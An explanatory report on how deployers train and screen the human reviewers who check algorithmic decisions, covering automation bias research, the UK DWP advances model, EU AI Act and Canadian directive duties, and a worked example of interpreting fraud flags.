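# Training and Screening the People Who Review Algorithmic Decisions

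## What a reviewer of algorithmic decisions does and how reviewers fail

Public bodies and companies use software to score, flag or make decisions about individuals, for example to identify benefit claims that look fraudulent, choose which job applicants to interview, or estimate who is likely to repay a loan. Because the software makes mistakes, the organisation using it (the deployer) often appoints reviewers, people who check its outputs about individuals before they take effect and can change or stop them. Deployers can train reviewers and can also screen them, which means checking, before or during an assignment, that they meet stated requirements. How much training and screening can achieve depends on what the job involves and how reviewers tend to fail.

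Officers at the United Kingdom's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) review requests that a machine-learning model has rated as likely to be fraudulent. People who have just applied for Universal Credit, a state benefit, can ask for an advance to cover their bills until the first payment arrives. The model estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent, and the department refers the riskiest requests to an officer. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record of December 2025, the officer reviews all the relevant information on the request and then approves or declines it. The officer sees no risk score and is not told that a model picked the case. To guard against human bias, the department also mixes in cases from a control group. A claimant who is refused can ask again or appeal, and the refusal does not automatically end the underlying benefit claim.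 The record lists no requirement that officers write down their reasons, and the department entered "N/A" under "Required training".

The department does keep the outcome, because it uses the officers' decisions to grade the model. In its fairness assessment of the same system, *Universal Credit Advances Model – Fairness Assessment* (2025), a flag counts as correct if the officer then refused payment, so an officer who wrongly turns down an honest claimant makes the model look better. Hiding the source of each referral limits this distortion. The department's main claim, that the model is about three times as effective as random selection at finding risky requests, rests on a comparison with a control group, and an officer who refuses too readily will do so in both groups. The officers' decisions also showed that the model flagged some age groups more often than claimants aged 35 to 44, even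 though officers confirmed a smaller share of those flags, and the department decided to retrain it.

An override is a reviewer's decision to reject or change the system's output. An officer who approves a flagged request has overridden the system, even if unaware of doing so. Overrides are the reason for having a reviewer, and the best-known threat to them is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without looking for, or heeding, evidence against it. Hiding the model from officers is one defence against that bias, but officers who do not know that a model exists cannot learn where it tends to be wrong.

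### Three ways to place a person in the process

A reviewer's job title is a poor guide to how much the reviewer can do. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) classify reviewers' roles using the oracle machine, a concept from computability theory. An oracle machine is a program that pauses at certain points, sends a question to an outside source, accepts whatever answer comes back and continues. In their scheme, the reviewer is the outside source. They count what they call real queries, where the computation can branch on the answer and the branches do not all lead to the same set of possible outputs. Being able to halt the whole process does not count as a real query.

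In "trivial monitoring", there are no real queries. The software computes the same result whatever the person thinks, and the person can only let it through or stop it. An "endpoint action" has exactly one real query, placed at the end so that the person's answer becomes the output. An "involved interaction" has more than one, possibly with no limit fixed in advance. Mathematicians would call these a total function, a many-one reduction and a Turing reduction, respectively.

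Chiodo and colleagues' standard example is a route planner. Under trivial monitoring, it offers the driver one route to take or ignore. Under endpoint action, it offers several routes, marked as fastest or most fuel-efficient, and the driver picks one. Under involved interaction, the driver types that they want to visit a sibling, then answers the planner's questions about when, with whom and with what luggage. Each answer shapes the next question, and the planner may end up recommending the train.

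Each arrangement places different demands on the reviewer. In trivial monitoring, the reviewer must stay attentive while almost nothing happens and have the courage to halt a process that everyone else expects to run. Reviewers typically fail here through fatigue, automation bias, or a feeling that they lack the authority to stop the process. In an endpoint action, the outcome depends on one judgement, and no later step will catch a mistake. The reviewer therefore needs a clear and complete display, enough time, and the knowledge to interpret it. Involved interaction requires stamina and a firm grasp of who is responsible for what, since small biases can accumulate over many exchanges. Chiodo and colleagues still prefer it because each question from the software reveals a little about how it works. They concede that it also makes it harder to trace whose contribution caused a bad result,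 and that a long series of exchanges may barely change the output.

The DWP officer performs an endpoint action with two possible answers. Formally, this is more than monitoring, but whether it is more in practice depends on the officer's conduct, because a reviewer who accepts every output adds nothing to the computation. Something close to this happened with SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. Banks formally made the loan decisions but relied so heavily on its scores that the EU's Court of Justice treated the scoring itself as the automated decision.

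### Four conditions for effective review

If the arrangement only determines what a reviewer could do, whether a given person does it well depends on something else. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. On their account, an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold to a degree sufficient for the context: there is an action that averts the risk; the overseer knows that the risk is present and which action averts it; they are able to carry out the action; and they want to.

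Sterz and colleagues argue that training could in principle help with all four. Their definitions also give a fair idea of what a screening test could observe and what only the deployer can supply.

| Condition | What it requires | What training can reach | What screening can check | What depends on the deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power to intervene ("causal power") | A real means of changing the system or its effects | Skill with the controls that exist | Very little, beyond the ability to use those controls | Most of it: the controls, the authority to use them, the time |
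| Understanding of the system ("epistemic access") | Enough knowledge of the situation to see a risk and know the remedy | A great deal | Knowledge and domain expertise, through tests | What the screen shows, and how long the reviewer may look |
| Self-control | The ability to choose a course of action and follow it through, attention included | Recognising one's own lapses early | Traits such as conscientiousness; not next month's exhaustion | Workload, monotony, rest |
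| Fitting intentions | The actual aim of reducing the risks that the review exists to reduce | Knowing what the role asks for | Open conflicts of interest; hidden motives hardly at all | Role conflicts, targets, what an override costs the reviewer |

The last row, fitting intentions, deserves the most attention because a programme can succeed on the other three and still produce a bad reviewer. Sterz and colleagues argue that a person with power, understanding and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome, but is effective only if they also have fitting intentions. Their example is a racist who oversees a university admissions system and deliberately overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. Better technical training would only make this person more efficient at discriminating.

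Ill will is probably rarer than conflicting duties. Another of their examples is a human-resources manager who must pick the strongest candidates and also correct the hiring software for unfairness. These duties conflict when correcting unfairness means inviting people who look weaker on paper, and a course on fairness doesn't remove that conflict. Reporting rules can create a similar problem. Having to explain a decision may make reviewers more attentive, but if only overrides require a report, a reviewer who doubts their own explanation has a reason to let the output stand. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that motivating and satisfying work could make fitting intentions more likely. This is a plausible inference from work psychology rather than a measured effect.

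The conditions also depend on one another. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on overseeing a drone in which participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable about the situation, and less causally connected to the crash that followed, than those who had one. They may have known just as much, despite feeling less knowledgeable. Still, if a deployer trains reviewers thoroughly but gives them nothing real to decide, they may stop seeing themselves as knowledgeable.

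### Failing to notice, and accepting what is wrong

Automation bias takes two forms, which need different remedies. In the first, the reviewer misses a problem, usually because the system has raised no alarm and the reviewer has stopped looking. In the second, the reviewer accepts a wrong output from the system despite available evidence against it.

A fatal crash illustrates failure to notice, though the person involved was watching a car rather than checking decisions about individuals. In March 2018 a test car operated by Uber struck and killed a pedestrian while driving itself. According to Chiodo and colleagues, who draw on the official investigation, the safety driver was supposed to keep hands over the wheel and a foot over the brake without touching either. The driver had not needed to do anything for 19 minutes, and was looking down from 6 seconds before impact. The software detected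 the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact and spent the next 4.1 seconds misclassifying what it had detected. The first warning came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react. The design relied on the driver to pay attention without prompting, in conditions that wear attention down. Sterz and colleagues point out that looking away from a reliable system is in a sense rational, since there are other things to do, and that a long run without bad consequences leads to what psychologists call "learned carelessness".

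A reviewer of individual decisions cannot catch errors in cases they never receive. DWP sends its officers the requests that the model rates as risky, plus a control sample, so they cannot catch fraud in the remaining requests, however alert they are. They can refuse to confirm a bad flag, so their main hazard is wrongly accepting one.

Wrongful acceptance is hard to measure, because someone who agrees with a wrong output may have made the same mistake independently. To exclude such cases, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024) asked participants to estimate the proportion of tumour cells on 20 tissue slides, first alone and then with an AI's estimate in view. It counted a case as automation bias only if the participant's first answer was right, the AI's was wrong, and the participant then changed to a wrong answer. *Stuck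 on Suggestions* (2026) used a similar count and divided it by the total number of AI-assisted assessments. This measure probably understates the harm that a suggestion can do, because it leaves out people whose first answer was wrong but who would have spotted the AI's error after a little more thought.

Reviewers also make the opposite mistake of dismissing correct outputs. In April 2025, an automated scanner at the Melbourne Cricket Ground flagged two men for a further check, but staff did not pass a metal detector over either of them, and both carried firearms into the ground. Chiodo and colleagues suggest that frequent false alarms may have led staff to distrust the scanner.

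### An experiment with 2,784 reviewers

The largest of these experiments, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), measured both kinds of error. The researchers recruited 2,784 people in the United States through the crowdworking site Prolific and had them check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. After a short tutorial and two worked examples, each participant saw ten tables, each with a proposed value, and was asked whether the value was correct. The researchers had written the values themselves, so they knew which ones were wrong.

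The researchers randomised three things. Half the participants had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one, while the others only had to mark it as wrong. The first three values were all correct for half the participants and all wrong for the rest. Finally, half could win a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate tenth. The researchers scored the remaining seven tables, four of which contained an error.

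Neither the opening run nor the bonus made any appreciable difference. Participants who had to supply a correction rejected fewer values, so they let more errors through but wrongly rejected fewer correct figures. Beck and colleagues emphasise the extra errors that got through, which fits the worry about paperwork on overrides. But accuracy did not fall. It was 68% with the duty to correct and 66% without, and the difference disappeared in the researchers' regression model. The added effort seems to have made people less willing to reject any value, but no worse at distinguishing correct values from errors. Whether that shift does harm depends on which kind of mistake is worse for the affected person.

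Those accuracy figures are less impressive than they look because, with four errors in seven tables, someone who rejected every value without reading it would have scored 57%.

The type of error affected accuracy far more than anything the researchers randomised. Participants caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of values copied from the wrong year or category. They caught 31% of the errors that required applying definitions from the tutorial, which also appeared at the bottom of every screen. In one table the proposed value was correct, but recognising this required knowing two methods of counting emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of participants got it right. Time spent on the tutorial did not correlate with accuracy. People can evidently compare a number with a table but struggle when the check requires understanding, which a few screens of instructions did not give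 them.

Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it, but they also rejected more correct values. The researchers had measured attitudes in a separate survey a week earlier, which only 1,230 of the participants took. They also could not assign scepticism at random, so the link may reflect some other difference between the groups.

Beck and colleagues had no group working without AI suggestions, so it is unclear how many of the missed errors came from automation bias and how many from not knowing emissions accounting. Their crowdworkers also had little at stake when checking company data, which limits how far the results apply to other reviewers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) includes nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In all four, experts did tasks that matched their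 work, and when similar studies did find the bias, the evidence was much weaker. Professional reviewers may well do better than the crowdworkers, at least while their expertise is fresh and their caseload allows them to use it.

### Checking a machine that outperforms the checker

Relying on expertise raises a difficulty that Bainbridge (1983) described in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about process-plant operators whose work automation had reduced to watching dials and taking over in emergencies. She argued that when very little happens on a display, even a highly motivated person cannot watch it effectively for more than about half an hour. (The Uber driver's 19 uneventful minutes fall well within that limit.) Her more serious point was that the plant installs the automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, yet asks the operator to check that the system is working.

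Bainbridge called the operator's job of checking a computer's decisions "an impossible task". If the decisions follow fully specified rules, the computer applies them faster and weighs more factors than a person can, so the operator cannot verify them in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the deployer brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why human judgement should prevail when the two disagree.

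Her argument is strongest where the reviewer has the same information as the machine and must repeat its reasoning, and weaker where the reviewer has information the machine lacks. The DWP model uses the characteristics of a claim, whereas the officer can examine everything available on that one claimant, and can see that a particular request is honest without being the better statistician. Recognising a mistake can also take less skill than avoiding one. Review is therefore most likely to work when reviewers have evidence of their own, and least likely when they are given only a score.

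Bainbridge observed that the first people to monitor an automated process are usually those who used to run it by hand, and that they rely on skills their successors will never acquire in the same way. People develop this knowledge by using it and getting feedback on whether it worked. If they are taught it in a classroom without practical exercises, they understand it poorly and soon forget it. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the greatest investment in training.

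## What the law requires of a reviewer's competence and training

If people soon forget classroom lessons without practice, as Bainbridge argued, a certificate of attendance is weak evidence that someone can do the job. Some legal rules only require the deployer to offer reviewers training, which a timetable and a set of slides would prove. Others require it to ensure competence, so a course is not enough if the reviewer still can't do the review. A rule can also require verification, either by testing reviewers or by keeping proof that they finished the course. The European Union's AI Act and the 2023 version of Canada's directive on automated decisions include duties of each kind, but the only verification either requires is that people completed their training.

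The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its most demanding duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, including certain systems used in biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

### What the provider must make possible

The provider's duties come first, because a reviewer cannot understand a system that its maker has not explained. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, the provider must supply a high-risk system in a form that enables the people overseeing it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

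- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the Act calls automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly, using whatever interpretation tools are available;
- decide in a particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
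- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it safely to a halt.

Most of this list fits two of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set out for effective review. Understanding the system and interpreting its output belong to what they call epistemic access, and overriding and stopping it belong to causal power. The list covers a third condition, self-control, only indirectly, in the item on automation bias, and a reviewer who knows about that bias can still give in to it. The list doesn't include the fourth condition, fitting intentions.

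The list is also almost entirely technical, although oversight under Article 14 is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A reviewer could know the system's error rates, read its scores correctly and be able to override it, yet never consider how a refusal affects the person refused.

An EU benefits agency would also have difficulty complying with Article 14 if it copied the arrangement at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, where officers don't know that a model selected the case. An officer who doesn't know about the model cannot understand its limitations or guard against relying on it too much. The agency might answer that it had assigned oversight to the analysts who monitor the model, and the words "as appropriate and proportionate" give it some room. But the analysts don't decide individual claims, and oversight under Article 14 depends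 on the overseer knowing about the system.

Providers can meet their oversight duties by building measures into the system, by specifying measures for the deployer to carry out, such as training, or both. Deployers must take steps to follow the instructions for use, so a provider could include a demanding course or even a test in those instructions. But providers have a commercial reason not to, because a product that needs expensively trained reviewers is harder to sell.

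### Whom the deployer may assign

Article 14 concerns what the system makes possible. The rule about the reviewer is a single sentence in the European Commission's *Article 26*, which requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, changes Articles 25 and 27 but not this sentence.

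The sentence describes what reviewers must have when the deployer assigns them, so the duty is to ensure competence. A deployer that offers a good course and then assigns someone who learned nothing from it has not complied. Reviewers must also have the necessary authority and support. A well-trained reviewer arguably lacks that authority if every override needs a manager's permission, and arguably lacks that support if they have only thirty seconds per case.

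Article 26 also implies some form of screening, since a deployer can hardly assign only competent people without finding out who they are. But it does not specify a qualification, a test or an interval for rechecking, and it does not require deployers to record how they judged competence. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reports that teams asked about this duty point to an organisational chart and assume that it is enough. Such a chart may show who has authority, but it is not evidence that they are competent.

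Deployers may already have better evidence. Article 26 requires them to keep the logs that a high-risk system generates automatically for at least six months, to the extent that they control those logs. If the logs record what reviewers did, the deployer could calculate each reviewer's agreement rate (the share of outputs accepted unchanged), though the article does not require this.

The Act requires a second reviewer for remote biometric identification systems, which identify people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. Under the text of Article 14(5) published by the European Commission, the deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement if they consider it disproportionate in law enforcement,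 migration, border control or asylum, where a false match can lead to someone's detention.

A second reviewer could catch many of the false matches that the first one confirms. If each reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 4% (0.2 × 0.2). However, more true matches will also fail. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of true matches, both will confirm only 81% (0.9 × 0.9), so 19% will fail.

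A second reviewer helps less when both reviewers lack the same knowledge. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, participants caught only 31% of the errors that required applying definitions from the tutorial. Two such reviewers would both miss nearly half of those errors (0.69 × 0.69) even if their mistakes were independent, and people who have taken the same inadequate course probably make the same mistakes. A second reviewer therefore can't replace the competence that Article 14(5) requires of each reviewer.

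Like the AI Act, the General Data Protection Regulation gives legal weight to the reviewer. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they have legal or similarly significant effects, so the Court of Justice had to determine who was really deciding in the SCHUFA case. Where the regulation allows such decisions on the basis of a contract or consent, it gives the person affected a right to human intervention, but it sets no training or competence requirements for the person who intervenes.

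### AI literacy before and after July 2026

Article 4 of the AI Act reaches much further than the rules on high-risk systems, because it applies to everyone who operates or uses an AI system on behalf of a provider or deployer. The Omnibus weakened it. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up edition of the Act, shows both versions. The original required organisations to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy". The version in force since 27 July 2026 requires measures "to support the development of AI literacy", and adds that organisations need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

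In the Omnibus's preamble, the European Parliament and Council give two reasons for the change. Stakeholders had reported that a strict duty did not suit every type of organisation, and data indicated that it added to the compliance burden, particularly for smaller firms. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Commission's November 2025 proposal would have removed the duty from organisations and left the Commission and member states to encourage literacy. Parliament rejected this in March 2026 and proposed the wording about support, which the final text follows closely.

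The change may be smaller in practice than it looks. The words "to their best extent" in the original article already gave some protection to organisations that tried and fell short. CMS's *European Commission clarifies literacy requirements under the AI Act*, a law firm's note on that article, advised organisations to keep records of their training sessions and said that formal certification was not required. Lewis Silkin (2026), another firm, similarly advises organisations to document training under the new version, without certifying anyone's competence.

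Organisations no longer have a target for literacy. When an organisation had to aim for a sufficient level, it first had to decide what would be sufficient for, say, a caseworker checking fraud flags. Under the new wording, it could show the caseworker the same introductory video every year without ever deciding this. If the system is high-risk, Article 26 will still require the organisation to decide, as Lewis Silkin also points out.

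The Act's definition of AI literacy, which the Omnibus kept, includes awareness of AI's risks and the "possible harm it can cause". Article 4 also directs organisations to consider the people on whom they will use the system. Both are closer to moral awareness than any of the five abilities listed in Article 14, but they now belong to the weakest of the Act's duties on competence.

### When the high-risk duties begin

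Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment tools, and to 2 August 2028 for those covered by EU product-safety law. The European Parliament and Council blame the delay on late technical standards and on member states being slow to set up supervisory authorities. Until December 2027, the softened Article 4 is the only part of the AI Act that requires EU deployers to develop their reviewers' competence.

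Systems already on the market may be exempt for longer. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's guide, says that a system in the first group that reaches the EU market before 2 December 2027 comes under the high-risk rules only if someone substantially modifies it after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. Private deployers have no such deadline, so a company that keeps using an unmodified recruitment tool from 2027 might never have to show that the person checking its rankings is competent.

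The postponement leaves time to define "necessary competence". The Omnibus's preamble calls on the Commission to have compliance support ready before the high-risk duties apply, and mentions guidance, standards and codes of practice. These could describe what a reviewer of each type of system should know.

### How Canada scales training with impact

In Canada's federal government, by contrast, the training required depends on how much harm a decision could do. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers technology that assists officials as well as technology that replaces them, so it applies even where a reviewer makes the final decision. Before using a system, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system at one of four impact levels.

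The directive's 2023 version required "adequate employee training" in the system's design, function and implementation, so that staff could review, explain and oversee it. It made a senior official, normally the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, responsible for providing the training. The standard for adequate training depended on the level.

That version was still in force in November 2024, when the Government of Canada proposed changes to it. The draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), treated training quite differently. It was not law, but comparing it with the version in force shows what the government was considering.

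| Level | Typical effects of a decision | Training in the 2023 version | Training in the November 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Reversible and brief | None | Role-based training in using the system and explaining it at a high level |
| II | Likely reversible, short-term | Documentation on the system's design and functionality | The same as Level I |
| III | Hard to reverse, ongoing | Documentation, plus courses that staff must complete | Recurring role-based training that includes the technical aspects of the system |
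| IV | Irreversible and perpetual | Documentation, recurring courses, and a means to verify that staff have completed them | The same as Level III |

Under the 2023 version of the directive, a reviewer at Level II might have received only a document as training. If a Canadian department had used a model like the DWP's to select requests for benefit advances, and the assessment had put it at Level II because refused claimants could ask again, the directive would not have required the officers to attend a course. This is less lax than it seems, because the directive also allowed systems at Levels I and II to decide without direct human involvement. It required courses at Levels III and IV, where a human had to make the final decision.

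The draft would have extended training to every level and made it recurring from Level III, whereas the 2023 version required recurring courses only at Level IV. It would also have tailored training to each employee's role, so that the person who maintains a model and the person who reviews its outputs would not have to take the same course. However, it had no equivalent of the 2023 requirement to verify completion.

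Another part of the draft would have required departments to document client complaints, unexpected impacts and human overrides, and to use the findings to correct problems. These records would have given departments some evidence of how review was working. A pattern of overrides can reveal a fault in the system, while complaints about outputs that reviewers accepted can show that the review itself is failing. Departments would do best to record overrides automatically, because reviewers are less likely to override an output if only overrides require paperwork.

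### Rules without a pass mark

None of these texts sets a minimum score, or requires the deployer to set one.

| Rule | Status | What it requires | What the deployer must verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4, original text | Replaced on 27 July 2026 | Best efforts to ensure sufficient AI literacy | Nothing specified |
| AI Act, Article 4, current text | In force | Measures to support AI literacy, with no guaranteed level | Nothing specified |
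| AI Act, Article 14(4) | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | A system that enables informed oversight (a duty on the provider) | Nothing specified |
| AI Act, Article 26(2) | Same dates | Reviewers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Nothing specified |
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Applies from 2 December 2027 | Two competent people to confirm a remote biometric match, with exceptions | The match itself, not the reviewers' competence |
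| Canadian directive, 2023 version | In force in November 2024 | Training that increases with the level of impact | At Level IV, that staff completed the training |
| Canadian directive, November 2024 draft | Proposal | Role-based training at every level | Nothing specified |

There is a reasonable case for leaving a pass mark out of the law. Someone who confirms face matches needs different knowledge from someone who checks a ranking of job applicants, and a score means little unless we know how hard the test was. With a pass mark of 75%, most participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment would probably have passed a test made up of wrong digits and failed one made up of errors that depended on definitions. If legislators set the pass mark but not the test, deployers would have a reason to choose easy cases.

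That argument counts against a single numerical standard for everybody, but the law could still require testing. It could require each deployer to set its own standard, explain why it is high enough for the decisions at stake, and record how each reviewer performed. A regulator investigating a wrongful refusal could then compare the reviewer's performance with that standard. Under Article 26 as it stands, the regulator would have to decide after the harm had occurred what competence was "necessary", while the deployer argued that its reviewer had enough.

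Under a separate directive on training in its public service, the Government of Canada (2023) already requires officials, where applicable, to complete a knowledge assessment at least every five years to validate the powers delegated to them. A deployer could treat a reviewer's authority to accept or reject an automated output the same way, and let it lapse unless the reviewer passes a new test.

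## Technical awareness: what a reviewer needs to know about the system

A deployer has to decide what its reviewers should know before it can test them. Much of this is technical awareness, which means knowing what the system can do, where and how often it errs, and how its errors appear in a case. For example, a technically aware officer who checks fraud flags knows what a flag predicts, roughly how many flags are wrong, which claimants the model tends to misjudge, and what a wrong flag looks like in the case file.

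General AI literacy is broader and shallower than technical awareness. Someone can know that machine-learning models find statistical patterns in past data and sometimes misjudge people, without knowing whether the model they are checking is wrong in one flag out of a hundred or in seventy. Technical awareness does not require the ability to build a model. It also differs from expertise in the subject, such as medicine, credit or welfare law. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), an issue of the European Data Protection Supervisor's TechDispatch series on technology, lists that expertise as a separate requirement, since perhaps only someone who knows radiology can check a system that looks for disease in MRI scans.

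Suppose a benefits agency can choose between two reviewers, a data scientist who knows the model's error rates but no welfare law, and a veteran caseworker who doesn't know how to interpret risk scores. The model flags a claimant with two addresses. If the rules let people keep a second address while caring for a relative, the claim may be honest, but the data scientist doesn't know the rule and confirms the flag. The caseworker recognises the situation at once. In a more ambiguous case, though, the caseworker takes a risk score of 0.9 to mean a 90% chance of fraud and refuses the claim. The score may not be a probability, because many models' scores only rank cases from less to more suspicious.

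Neither the data scientist nor the caseworker has full technical awareness. The data scientist knows how often the model errs but cannot recognise an error in a file. Recognising one depends partly on subject expertise, so technical awareness and subject expertise overlap. The caseworker is probably the better candidate, since an agency can explain a score in an afternoon but needs longer to teach welfare law.

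TechDispatch describes a real example of the caseworker's problem. Police officers in the Basque Country, and later judges, have used a tool called EPV-R since 2010 to estimate the risk of severe intimate partner violence. Many of them reportedly had too little training to interpret its scores, were unsure how to use them in a decision, and sometimes followed them uncritically. Advisers in Polish job centres also lacked training. Between 2014 and 2019 they could override an algorithm that sorted jobseekers into three groups, but they had excessive workloads and some of their managers discouraged or forbade overrides, so better training alone would probably have changed little.

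In *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?*, the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains why an accurate model can still be wrong about a particular person. The person may be an outlier, whose circumstances differ greatly from those in the data used to build the model. A design choice may also cause the error. If the developers sorted ages into bands such as 20–39, the model treats a 39-year-old claimant like a 20-year-old and differently from a 40-year-old. Reviewers can learn to check for unusual histories and for values close to the edge of a band.

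### What a flag means: a worked example

Take an agency that receives 10,000 claims, 200 of them fraudulent. Its system flags 180 of the fraudulent claims and 490 of the honest ones. (The figures are illustrative.)

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The supplier could truthfully advertise that the system catches 90% of fraud, wrongly flags only 5% of honest claims, and classifies 95% of all claims correctly. But an officer looking at a flagged claim needs to know what share of flags are right, which is 180 out of 670, or 27%. This share is low because honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to 1, so the system flags more honest claims (490) than fraudulent ones (180).

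An officer who has heard only that the system is "90% accurate" on fraud will probably infer that a flagged claimant is 90% likely to be a fraudster, and so expect to reject about 67 of the 670 flags. Even if all 67 rejections are correct, the officer will refuse 423 honest claimants. The officer will agree with the system 90% of the time, which a manager might take as a sign that the system works well. An officer who judged every flagged claim correctly would agree with it 27% of the time.

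Officers who learn that 73% of flags are wrong may make the opposite mistake and treat flags as worthless. A flag raises the probability of fraud from 2% to 27%, while only about one unflagged claim in 470 is fraudulent. If officers dismissed every flag, they would be right 73% of the time, but they would pay all 180 fraudulent claims the system had found.

The officer can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to combine a flag with what is in the file. Before the flag, the odds of fraud are 1 to 49. The system flags 90% of fraudulent claims and 5% of honest ones, so a flag is 18 times as likely if the claim is fraudulent. Multiplying the odds by 18 gives 18 to 49, which is the same 27%. Suppose the officer then finds that the employer named on the form has no record of the claimant, which happens with 60% of fraudulent claims and 10% of honest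 ones. This is six times as likely if the claim is fraudulent, so the odds become 108 to 49, a probability of 69%.

The second multiplication is valid only if the missing record and the flag are separate pieces of evidence. If the model uses employment records, it may have flagged the claim because the record was missing, in which case the officer is counting one fact twice. An officer who does not know which data the model uses cannot tell whether this has happened.

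The 27% depends on how common fraud is among the agency's claims, as well as on the software. If 1,000 of 10,000 claims were fraudulent and the system's error rates stayed the same, it would flag 900 fraudulent claims and 450 honest ones, so 67% of its flags would be correct. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of errors in the United States' food-benefit programme, assumes that 80% of flags correspond to real errors. A reviewer who moved from such a programme to the agency in the example would need to learn that a flag there is much less likely to be correct.

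Whether 69% is enough to refuse a claim depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Let H be the harm of refusing an honest claimant, F the harm of paying a fraudulent one, and p the probability of fraud. Refusal does less expected harm than payment when p × F > (1 − p) × H, that is, when p > H / (H + F). If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50%. A flag alone does not reach it, but a flag together with the missing employment record does. If refusing an honest claimant is three times as harmful, the threshold rises to 75% and the officer needs more evidence. A flag alone would justify refusal only if paying a fraudulent claim did more than 2.7 times as much harm as refusing an honest one.

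Few officers will do this arithmetic for each claim, and they don't have to. But they need to know that a flag alone is weak evidence, and which error the agency considers worse. The agency should make that judgment, because otherwise one officer could pay a claimant whom another would refuse. Phoning the claimant is often better than paying or refusing straight away, because a call takes little time and can greatly raise or lower the probability.

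*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) also treats the two errors separately. Its method uses a fraud score to decide whether to approve, review or block each transaction. The organisation sets one limit on the share of approved transactions that are fraudulent and another on the share of blocked transactions that are honest. In the benefits example, if the agency paid every unflagged claim, 0.2% of the paid claims would be fraudulent, and if it refused every flagged claim, 73% of the refused claims would be honest. An agency might tolerate the first figure but hardly the second, so the officers who check flags are there mainly to protect honest claimants from wrongful refusal.

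### What training should contain

TechDispatch lists seven things that reviewer training should include or take into account. The second and third columns below apply them to the benefits agency.

| Training content | For the benefits officer | Error it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| How the system works, including its capabilities and limitations | Which data the model uses and what a flag means | Reading a flag as proof, or counting the same evidence twice |
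| Sample failures and how to respond to them | Wrong flags on claimants with unusual histories | Accepting a wrong flag because it looks like any other |
| Procedures | When to approve, reject or give reasons | Noticing a problem but letting the output stand |
| Tools | The controls for releasing a payment or correcting the system | Deciding to override and failing to carry it out |
| The purpose of the review | Which of the two errors to watch for most | Rejecting flags too rarely or too readily |
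| Criteria for cases without an objectively right answer | What counts as a good reason for a late form | Deferring to the system for want of a standard |
| Tailoring to prior knowledge | Risk scores for the caseworker, benefit rules for the data scientist | Whichever error a standard course would leave uncorrected |

No item on the list requires the reviewer to learn how often the system is wrong, which is a serious gap. A sample of failures doesn't show the error rate, since ten wrong flags could come from fifteen flags or from a thousand. An officer could finish a course covering all seven items and still wrongly believe that nine flags in ten are right.

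Reviewers should watch for different errors depending on the purpose of the review. TechDispatch contrasts a bank that flags a legitimate transaction, which inconveniences a customer, with a hospital that misses a breast cancer, which can be fatal. Telling reviewers which errors to watch for changes how readily they reject an output, but it does not help them distinguish wrong outputs from right ones. For that, they need to know the failure cases and understand how the system works.

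Reviewers can easily be taught a procedure and still ignore it. A case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a recruiting manager who uses a tool that rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review every score, but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The number of applications may be enough to explain this. But the manager also can't tell from the rule what a review might find. Knowing that, say, one in eight red candidates was suitable would give the manager a reason to look.

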